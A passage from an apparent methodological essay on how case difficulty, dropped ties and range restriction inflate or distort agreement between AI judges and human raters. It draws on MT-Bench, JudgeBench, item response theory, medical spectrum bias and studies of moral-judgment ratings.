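The base rate is 50% in every row, so it can't explain the drop in kappa. Sensitivity and specificity both equal raw agreement in this example, so they fall too, and Youden's J equals kappa. Although J doesn't depend on the base rate, it still varies with the difficulty of the cases.

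The mix can also reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose a rival judge matches the moderators on 92% of easy posts and 80% of hard ones. It scores 0.90 on the sample with 80% easy posts, just behind the forum's judge, but 0.82 on the sample with 80% hard posts, where it leads by 11 points. The forum's judge scores higher whenever easy posts make up more than three quarters of the sample, so a developer who tests on typical posts would pick the judge that does much worse on hard ones.

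### Three meanings of "hard"

A case can be hard for people, hard for the model, or close to the line between two verdicts. These three kinds of cases overlap less than one might expect.

A threat phrased as a local in-joke may be obvious to moderators but missed by the judge. A tired moderator may miss a single threatening sentence in a 3,000-word post that the judge finds easily. A mild insult may be clear to everyone but so near the edge of the forum's definition of "harmful" that reasonable readers disagree about whether it qualifies. If the forum changes its definition, other posts become borderline, although no post has become harder to understand.

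In *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions about one author's collected writings, a person and an AI judge each graded 200 answers from 0 to 3. Their grades had a correlation of 0.78, and they disagreed mainly over whether a partly correct answer deserved a 1 or a 2. The same two graders would probably have agreed less on a sample with more partly correct answers.

JudgeBench, one of the test sets Norman and colleagues compared, consists of cases chosen to be hard for a model. To build it, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer difficult exam, puzzle and programming questions several times each. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, then paired a right answer with a wrong one for the judge to choose between. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to recognise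 the correct answer.

Tan and colleagues tested this by building a second set from the answers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude picked the right answer in 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs but only 44.8% of its own. (Each pair was shown in both orders and contradictory verdicts counted as errors, so a judge can score below 50% without favouring wrong answers.) GPT-4o did about equally badly on both sets, with 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. The Claude pairs therefore seem harder in general, but especially hard for Claude. A developer who builds a test set from one judge's failures will underrate that judge compared with its rivals.

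### Estimating ability and difficulty separately

Exam designers have long had a similar problem. A student who gets 80% on an easy exam may be weaker than one who gets 60% on a hard exam. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by giving each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

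P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. The formula gives the forum judge's scores of 97% on easy posts and 65% on hard ones if the judge has an ability of 2 and the posts have difficulties of −1.5 and 1.4. A judge with an ability of 1 would get 92% of the easy posts and 40% of the hard ones right. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers have to fix the zero point, usually at the average.

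Estimating these values requires verdicts from several judges on the same cases. A case that most judges get wrong receives a high difficulty, and a judge that gets such cases right receives a high ability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the right and wrong verdicts. If the model fits, a judge's ability doesn't depend on whether its sample was easy. GLAD, a model for crowdsourced labels, also uses ability and difficulty. *AGORA* (2026), which combines the ratings of several AI judges, dates GLAD to 2009.

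In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied the Rasch model to 17 small open-weight LLMs that graded students' science answers. Each LLM chose one of five labels, such as "correct" or "contradictory", and the researchers compared its choice with an expert's. They added a term to the Rasch model for LLMs that do unusually well or badly on a particular question. After fitting the model, they sorted the answers into five equal groups by difficulty.

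Accuracy fell from each group to the next, but at different rates. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, one of two datasets, Google's Gemma-3-12B matched the experts on 16.6% of answers and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 2.1%. Both are below the 20% that random guessing among five labels would give. This is partly because the difficulty estimates came from the same 17 models' mistakes, so the hardest group consists of answers that nearly all of them got wrong. Some of those answers may also have a wrong expert label.

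How steeply each model declined is more informative. The slopes on the two datasets correlated at 0.84, and Cong and colleagues interpret the slope as a fairly stable trait of each model. Part of this correlation could reflect overall ability, since the Rasch model also predicts different slopes for strong and weak graders. On hard answers, the models increasingly chose "partially correct" when another label was right, and they often marked partially correct answers as "correct". Answers that differed from the reference answer or from other students' answers tended to be harder, though no single feature predicted difficulty well.

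The estimates of ability were also much more stable than those of difficulty. When the researchers fitted the model separately to two random halves of the answers, the two sets of ability estimates correlated at above 0.99. When they split the 17 graders instead, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at about 0.79. A developer with only two or three judges would get a poor estimate of how hard any one case is.

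Difficulty for AI judges is also a poor guide to difficulty for people. The same team studied this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), using 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted an extended Rasch model to each group's ratings. The model predicts a rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion being rated. Large gaps between the actual and predicted ratings mark a summary as hard to rate on that criterion, for reasons the model doesn't capture.

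Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and quality, this measure of hardness had a correlation of only 0.145 between people and models. The result was similar with only the three expert raters and the seven largest models. These two groups ranked the summaries in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but their rank correlation for hardness was 0.09.

Counting cases gives the same impression. The researchers called a case hard for a group if its difficulty was above that group's median, so half of the cases were hard for each group. If difficulty for people and for models were unrelated, 25% of cases would be easy for people and hard for models, and the actual figure was 23%.

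Ratings for consistency were hard for the models more often than for people (75% versus 51%), perhaps because small models have difficulty checking a summary's facts against the article. For coherence, 35% of the ratings were hard for the models and 57% for people.

This evidence is limited because the largest model had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current judges have. Cases also counted as hard when their ratings were unpredictable, and unpredictable ratings are not necessarily wrong. Each human figure comes from at most eight ratings, and the noise from so few ratings pulls a correlation towards zero. Still, the evidence is a good reason to doubt that a sample of cases on which people disagree will also contain the cases on which the AI judge fails.

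Item response theory can also describe closeness to the line. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a version for graded scores. It estimates the quality of each thing judged, together with the thresholds at which a judge moves from one score to the next:

P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (quality − threshold for k)))

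Here a is how sharply the judge discriminates. An answer whose quality is at a threshold is equally likely to get the higher or the lower score. With a = 2, an answer 0.25 above the threshold gets the higher score 62% of the time, and an answer 1 above it does so 88% of the time. Even two judges with identical standards will therefore disagree on some answers near a threshold.

Choi and colleagues estimated these values for several versions of the same prompt, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. If such edits change the scores, the judge is unreliable, and no comparison with people is needed to show it. Their method separates how a judge tends to score from the quality of the answers, but unlike the Rasch model, it doesn't estimate a difficulty for each answer.

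### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978. When a study compares people with advanced disease to healthy volunteers, a diagnostic test looks more accurate than it will be in a clinic, where many patients have early disease or another illness with similar symptoms.

The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which diagnostic accuracy was 14 times higher in studies whose patients had symptoms. (A factor of 14 makes sense for a measure such as an odds ratio, but not for a percentage of correct diagnoses.) More recently, *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* warns that many high accuracy figures for cancer markers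 come from comparing diagnosed, often advanced cases with healthy people, and don't carry over to screening people without symptoms.

*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* evaluated COVID-19 antibody tests on a random sample of the population. To show how selection affects results, the researchers then removed all 241 blood samples with intermediate values on the reference test, leaving 615 that were clearly positive or clearly negative. The removed samples made up 28% of the total and were the ones a test is most likely to get wrong. AI researchers do something similar when they drop ties between two answers or test moral judgment on clear-cut scenarios.

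The spectrum effect is also a reason sensitivity and specificity may not carry over to another base rate. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. A likely reason is that people with the disease tend to have milder cases where it is rare, and those without it tend to be healthier.

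Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on a sample in which half the posts are harmful. For a forum where 5% are harmful, the formula from the previous section predicts a kappa of 0.43. But if the forum's harmful posts are harder to recognize and its harmless ones easier, the judge might have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 there, which would give a kappa of 0.66. The predicted kappa would then be much too low, even though the judge would catch only 80% of the harmful posts instead of the expected 90%.

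According to the radiology review, some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because a result from a narrow group of patients is correct for that group.

### Close pairs and ties in MT-Bench

The best-known early evidence for AI judges showed how much their agreement with humans depends on the difficulty of the cases. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflicted, the researchers counted the result as a tie.

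The paper's headline was that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure leaves out ties. For answers to the opening questions, the results were:

| | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 |
| People with one another | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 |

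GPT-4 and people agreed on 66% of all comparisons. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the comparisons, and the two agreed on 85% of the clearer pairs that remained. The counts imply that they agreed on only about 32% of the removed comparisons, those in which both declared a tie. The overall 66% is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of comparisons in each group.

Dropping ties can be reasonable. If two answers are equally good, a developer who wants the better one loses nothing when the judge picks either. But the rule also lets a judge remove its own difficult cases, because contradictory verdicts count as ties. Zheng and colleagues found a striking example in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous chatbots:

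| AI judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

When ties are included, GPT-4 leads the other two judges by at least ten points. Without ties, its lead is three or four points, largely because the weaker judges gave fewer usable verdicts. According to the researchers, GPT-4 gave more untied verdicts because it is more decisive and less affected by the order of the answers.

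The untied pairs also varied in difficulty. For each pair of chatbots in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues measured how much more often one won than the other. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose with this gap, from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant, so many comparisons were lopsided. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70% than to the published 85%.

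These results concern models from 2023. Judges have improved a great deal since, but not equally on every kind of case.

### Current judges on three test sets

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. Besides Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose kappas appeared earlier, the table shows three more judges and the full range:

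| AI judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Range for all 21 judges | 0.376–0.511 | 0.271–0.875 | 0.616–0.898 |

Strong judges now do well on difficult cases that have a right answer. Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench to be hard, and the best general-purpose model of 2024 scored 64% on it. In a newer study, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer in 96% of JudgeBench pairs. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Tan and colleagues required the judge to give the same verdict when the two answers were swapped. GPT-4o scored 57% under their rules and 67% in the newer study. But the difference in rules accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

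On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, no judge's kappa was far above 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had nearly twice GPT-4o's kappa on JudgeBench (0.606 versus 0.309), but almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.457 versus 0.451).

Which test set is hardest depends on the judge. Llama has its lowest kappa on JudgeBench, while Opus has its lowest on MT-Bench. The rate at which judges change their verdict when the two answers swap places follows the same pattern. For Llama it rises from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench, while for Opus it falls from 4% to 2%. Llama ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so its MT-Bench score would be a poor guide for a developer who wanted it to check maths.

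The JudgeBench figures may even be too low for some models. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep conditions comparable. Reasoning helps on this test set. Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% at low reasoning effort and 81% at high effort.

The order of the answers in each case also affects the score. RewardBench's standard setup for judges that write out their verdicts puts every preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "A". This makes kappa 0 for every judge, however good. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to get the values in the table.

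### The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench was on average 38.6 points higher than kappa, at about 83% compared with 0.44. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, which they put at about one third because people can answer "A", "B" or "tie". The arithmetic doesn't support this. With 85% raw agreement and chance agreement of one third, kappa would be:

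(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The paper gives about 0.48. Even if there were only two equally common labels and chance agreement were 0.50, kappa would be 0.70.

The likely explanation is that the two numbers cover different cases. The paper defines its raw figure to exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The 2023 results fit this reading. GPT-4 and people agreed on 66% of comparisons with ties included. With chance agreement of one third, that gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the values for the best judges in 2026.

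If chance agreement is one third, an average kappa of 0.44 implies raw agreement of about 63% on all comparisons, compared with 83% when ties are dropped. Dropping ties would then account for about 20 of the 38.6 points in the gap, and correcting for chance would account for the other 19 or so. If the judges never declared a tie themselves, the share due to ties would be about 16 points. Either way, much of what looks like a flaw in raw agreement comes from dropping the closest cases.

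RewardBench, where people's labels include no ties, supports this explanation. When two labels are equally common, kappa should equal 2 × raw agreement − 1. For GPT-5.4, raw agreement is 0.940, so the expected kappa is 0.880, and the reported value is 0.879. For Llama, raw agreement is 0.892, so the expected kappa is 0.784, and the reported value is 0.769. The large unexplained gap appears only on the test set with ties.

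With a kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench, the best AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In the 2023 study, with ties included, people agreed with one another on 63% of comparisons for the opening questions and 67% for the follow-ups, which is a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50 by the same calculation. Many of these comparisons are between answers that people consider equally good.

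## Clear-cut scenarios and high correlations in moral judgment

Leaving out ties raised agreement on MT-Bench because it removed the closest comparisons. The choice of scenarios can have a similar effect in studies of moral judgment. Researchers typically ask people and a model to rate acts on a scale from very immoral to very moral, then correlate the model's ratings with the average human ratings. If nearly every act is plainly good or plainly bad, a model can get a correlation close to 1 without being able to tell a bad act from a slightly worse one.

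The best-known result of this kind comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios included shouting at a waiter, taking someone else's parking spot and rescuing a person from an oncoming car. After the model was shown 16 other scenarios as examples, its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. Within one of the five datasets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 across genders and age groups. The researchers also checked that the model had not memorised the scenarios.

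Dillion and colleagues had doubted that a language model could do this and called the finding "just one anecdote". Some readers were less careful. *Using AI to shape public policy*, in the Canberra Times, took a correlation of over 0.93 to mean that human and AI moral evaluations were "almost identical", and proposed using ChatGPT to help evaluate policy decisions.

### How the spread of scenarios changes a correlation

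The correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the differences among the cases. Suppose the average human ratings of a set of scenarios have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the model's rating is the human average plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.82. The correlation is then 0.95. If we keep only scenarios whose average human ratings are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.75, the correlation drops to 0.67, even though the model's errors are no larger.

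Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation over the wide range and u is the narrower spread divided by the wider one, the correlation over the narrow range is:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The term 1 − r² stands for the scatter of the model's ratings around a straight line, and r²u² for the part that follows the human averages. Narrowing the range shrinks only the second. With r = 0.95, the formula gives:

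| Spread of the human averages, compared with the original set | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 |
| Half | 0.84 |
| Three tenths | 0.67 |
| One fifth | 0.52 |
| One tenth | 0.29 |

One of the scenarios behind the newspaper's claim was telling a dirty joke at a Holocaust memorial. The options in a real policy debate seldom differ morally as much as that joke and an act of rescue do, so the correlation for policy options would probably be well below 0.93 even if the model's errors stayed the same size.

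The formula assumes that the model's errors stay the same size and that its ratings rise in a straight line with human ratings. A model that rates extreme acts well but middling ones badly would do worse than the formula predicts.

### A rater with only two answers

Two years later, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) collected new ratings for 30 of the 464 scenarios, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Each of the 374 US-based participants rated either the original scenarios or a reworded version. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated each version ten times. Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

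For the original wording, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.97 to 0.99, so the 2023 result held up, with even higher correlations. But none of the 30 scenarios has an average human rating near the middle, between −1.96 (whipping a pony that broke loose) and 2.40 (turning down a well-paid job at a weapons company on principle). People rated 16 acts as clearly good and 14 as clearly bad.

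Imagine a rater that can only answer "good" or "bad" and always picks the right side. Its correlation with the human averages would be 0.992. Schröder and colleagues don't report this figure, which is a new calculation from their published averages. It works as follows:

- The 16 good acts have a mean rating of 2.99, and the 14 bad ones have a mean of −2.75.
- Within each group the ratings are close together, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.43.
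- The gap between the two groups therefore accounts for 98.3% of all the variance in the human averages.
- The correlation is the square root of that share, or 0.992.

GPT-4o-mini's correlation, computed from the same averages, is 0.991. On this set, a rater that doesn't distinguish degrees of right and wrong does as well as the model.

The model's agreement with people looks very different within each group. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with the human averages at −0.09 among the 16 good acts and 0.56 among the 14 bad ones. Both values are rough because there are so few scenarios, and the true correlation for the good acts could be moderately positive or negative. About 190 people rated each scenario, so the human averages for the good acts are accurate to within about 0.1. Their spread is three times that, so sampling noise in the averages is not the main reason for the low correlation.

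Earlier models could predict whether people would call an act immoral, with a correlation of 0.79. Dillion and colleagues objected that a yes/no judgment loses nuance, since most people consider both murder and lying immoral but murder much worse. They presented GPT-3.5 as an advance because it rated acts on a continuous scale. But on the 30 scenarios, a yes/no rater can also reach a very high correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 is an advance.

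The calculation covers only those 30 scenarios. The full set of 464 may contain more acts rated near the middle of the scale, which would make the task harder for a good/bad rater. Such a rater would have a correlation of 0.87 if human averages were spread evenly over the scale, and 0.80 if they followed a bell curve centred on neutral. GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.95 is higher than both. Researchers can calculate this baseline from the human ratings alone, and it makes a model's correlation much easier to interpret.

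### Rewordings that change the meaning

The reworded scenarios in Schröder and colleagues' study keep most of the original words but describe a different act, sometimes by changing a single letter. The researchers predicted that people would respond to the new meaning and that the models would mostly respond to the familiar words. Some of the changes had these effects on the average ratings:

| Original act | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
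|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour | on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
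| Driving an hour out of one's way for a friend | a second out of one's way | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

People's average rating changed sides on eight of the 30 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini's never did.

The next table shows each model's correlation with people on both versions and how far its ratings moved on average. The last row is another new calculation, for a good/bad rater that repeats its original answers after the rewording.

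| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Good/bad rater that ignores the rewording | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini is almost indistinguishable from the rater in the last row. Its remaining correlation of 0.53 does not require understanding the new sentences, because acts that were originally good still tended to get higher human ratings after the change.

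Range restriction explains only a small part of the drop. The standard deviation of the human averages is 1.27 for the reworded scenarios, compared with 2.89 for the originals. Given that difference, the formula predicts that a correlation of 0.99 would fall to about 0.95, and GPT-3.5's 0.97 to about 0.87. The actual correlations were far lower, so the models must have made much larger errors on the reworded scenarios than on the originals.

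Schröder and colleagues' conclusion that language models generalise by similarity of wording instead of meaning fits GPT-4o-mini well, but it is too strong as a claim about all four models. Llama's and Centaur's ratings shifted about half as far between the two versions as people's did. People's ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, and neither model's correlation differed significantly from the human one after correction for multiple tests. But when the researchers compared regression lines, they found that both models responded to the changes differently from people (p = 0.007 for Llama and 0.003 for Centaur). Centaur did no better than the ordinary Llama model it came from, even though its makers trained it specifically to imitate participants in psychology experiments.

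The reworded scenarios are also harder for people. Some are bizarre, such as blocking one's wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens. Participants disagreed more about them: the typical standard deviation of individual ratings of a scenario rose from about 1.6 to 2.3. The published figures make it possible to estimate how well one randomly chosen person's rating predicts the average. The correlation is about 0.87 for the original scenarios but only 0.49 for the reworded ones, which is no better than most of the models. (The estimate counts differences in how strictly people use the scale as disagreement, so it may be a little harsh on them.)

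That comparison makes the models' low scores look less bad, but it doesn't excuse their errors. When people rate whether it is wrong to cut off an elder's beard to shave him, averaging their ratings partly cancels out individual quirks. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same wrong answer ten times, so asking it more often would not help.

### High correlations with gaps on most scenarios

A model's ratings can also correlate almost perfectly with people's and still be wrong on the original, clear-cut scenarios, because correlation doesn't measure whether a model is consistently too harsh or too generous. GPT-4o-mini gave a more extreme rating than people did on 29 of Schröder and colleagues' 30 original scenarios, and the average gap was 0.9 points. If a forum removed every post describing an act rated −3 or lower, it would remove posts about five of the 14 bad acts using the average human ratings,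 but all 14 using GPT-4o-mini's.

Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher, led a study that found the same pattern in a larger sample. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the results. The study compared ratings from 940 people with predictions from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used. The 60 situations included neutral ones as well as moral and immoral ones. The predictions were highly correlated with the human ratings but clearly differed from them on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did and bad acts lower.

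The models also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of this difference comes from averaging, since the mean of many ratings can fall between whole numbers, while a single rater tends to use round ones. But a model that gives the same score to acts people rate very differently can't rank those acts, even if it separates good acts from bad ones well.

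Rescaling the model's ratings would easily correct a constant exaggeration, but it can't separate two acts that received the same score, so the clumping is a more serious problem.

### Kidney allocation and conflicting considerations

In the studies so far, each scenario had one act to rate. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) instead tested choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. The researchers took 14 pairs from an earlier study with human participants and gave them to several models, 60 times each.

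In nine of the pairs, the patients differed in only one respect. In these cases, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The exception was the number of dependents, where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer and people preferred patients with more.

The other five pairs involved a trade-off, such as between age and dependents. Like people, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the patient with more dependents when everything else was equal. But their choices did not match people's when the patients also differed in age and drinking.

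A simple model of the decision shows how both results can be true. Suppose a judge adds up points for each patient:

score = (weight for youth × youth) + (weight for sobriety × sobriety) + (weight for dependents × dependents)

If two patients differ only in dependents, the first two terms cancel out. The choice then shows whether the weight for dependents is positive or negative, but not how large it is. A judge could give dependents a hundredth of the weight that people do and still match them on every such pair. Only a trade-off can reveal the relative weights, because there one consideration has to outweigh another. A judge can therefore pass a test set of one-sided comparisons, like one of extreme acts, by knowing only which way each consideration counts.

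Dickerson and colleagues report that the models diverged from people in the same scenarios where people disagreed among themselves. The models nearly always gave the same answer to the same pair. Between 0.2% and 6% of their responses went against the majority choice, compared with about 17% of human responses.

The evidence comes from only fourteen pairs, which the researchers designed to isolate value judgments, not to imitate the work of a transplant centre. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models substantially closer to people's choices, so the divergence can be reduced. But a developer would discover the need for this training only by including trade-offs in the test.

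Dillion and colleagues had already suggested that GPT-3.5 struggled where two values conflict, such as loyalty to a team and good sportsmanship. In their data, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Such cases were too few, or the errors too small, to bring the correlation below 0.95.

### Separate sets for clear and ambiguous scenarios

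Researchers can keep clear-cut scenarios from obscuring the results on ambiguous ones by reporting the two groups separately. The research organisation FAR AI and Columbia University did this in a study of 28 models and about 1,360 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT, Claude & Co share moral values*. In one clear-cut scenario, a driver approaches a pedestrian and can either brake or accelerate.

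*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports that the models tended to agree with people in clear scenarios. In ambiguous ones, most models were uncertain, but a few large proprietary models shared a set of definite preferences. A pooled score over all the scenarios would have obscured this difference between clear and ambiguous cases.

People's ratings, not the model's, should determine which scenarios are ambiguous. If a researcher labels a scenario "clear" because models answer it consistently, the models will do well on clear scenarios by construction.

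### Results for newer models

All of the models in these studies are much weaker than the best ones now available. No one seems to have published results from using the leading models of 2026 to repeat Dillion and colleagues' test, the rewording experiment or Grizzard's comparison. The newer evidence concerns different tasks.

In the most relevant study, Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim tested models on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas to examine AI advice in legal decisions (abstract quoted in Roth, 2026, *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*). They first found a pronounced mismatch between GPT models and people. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian", meaning that it chose whatever produced the best total outcome, and it essentially ignored instructions to follow moral rules instead. They then repeated the experiment with four models from other companies. Claude Sonnet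 4.6 came closest to people, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias. The abstract doesn't include a measure of how close Claude came, but the results show that newer models differ considerably from one another on contested cases.

Courts have to decide what is "reasonable" in cases about contracts, accidents and much else. Law professor Christopher Buccafusco and colleagues at Duke University asked whether chatbots judge reasonableness as people do. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that the chatbots performed well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others.

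Older findings that models miss changes in wording are more likely to be out of date than findings about how they weigh moral considerations. Models made huge gains on JudgeBench cases, which have a correct answer, while their agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench barely changed. Noticing that someone is shaving an elder instead of shaming him is more like a JudgeBench task, and a strong model of 2026 would probably manage it. Weighing a patient's age against the number of children who depend on that patient is more like matching people's preferences on MT-Bench. This is a guess based on other tests, but it would be easy to test the rewordings directly because Schröder and colleagues published all 30 pairs with their human ratings.

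Even with a better result on those 30 pairs, the original scenarios could not distinguish an excellent model from a crude one, because a rater that only labeled each scenario good or bad would still get a correlation of 0.99 on them.

### Why test sets contain so many clear-cut scenarios

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. They found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios, and argue that this may not test the moral reasoning that real use requires.

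Curated scenarios are popular because many studies need clear cases. A researcher who needs a correct label for each scenario will prefer ones on which people agree, and a psychologist studying reactions to cruelty needs acts that are unmistakably cruel. Dillion and colleagues drew their scenarios from studies of the second kind, which were not designed to test AI. Scenarios that suit their original purpose can be a poor test of how well a model makes fine distinctions.

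People who curate test cases also do some of the judge's work in advance. In the sentence about the pony, the writer has already picked out the three facts that matter: the whip, the animal and the reason for whipping it. A moderator reading a thread of 200 comments has to find such facts first, and may have to recognise that an important one is missing. In a related point, Dillion and colleagues suggested that moral judgments might be especially easy for language models to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that a model can readily detect, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim.

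Some researchers have started to test the steps that lead to a moral verdict. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, describes a 2025 framework that checks whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them and notice missing information. It also describes MoReBench, which has 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by experts for assessing a model's reasoning. Such tests don't depend on a single correct verdict, so they can include dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

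### Uses for which clear-cut scenarios are enough

A high correlation on clear-cut scenarios is still good evidence when the target cases are spread as widely as the tested ones. There is then no range restriction, so 0.95 is the right correlation to expect.

Dillion and colleagues suggested that psychologists could use models to try out ideas, to pilot new questionnaire items before paying participants, and as a further check after collecting human data. They advised researchers to let the model's ratings shift their existing beliefs only slightly. They also pointed out that a model is better at approximating the average person than at reproducing the variation among people, which makes it unsuitable for studying how people differ.

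A psychologist piloting a study who needs 20 clearly wrong acts and 20 clearly right ones can rely on a model that sorts acts correctly into the two categories. Finding pairs of equally wrong acts, so that an experiment can vary something else, also requires accurate ranking within a category, and GPT-4o-mini's correlations within the two categories were −0.09 and 0.56. If the psychologist creates new items by changing a few words in old ones, as researchers often do to isolate a single factor, the model may miss the difference the experiment is meant to test.

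A small pilot in which people rate a few dozen target cases can show how clear-cut those cases are. If the ratings fall into two distant clusters, the model mainly needs to place each case on the correct side. If many ratings lie near the middle, the developer needs to know how well the model's ratings correlate with human ratings among those middle cases, which the correlation across the whole scale doesn't show.

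## Contested cases, excluded cases and the human yardstick

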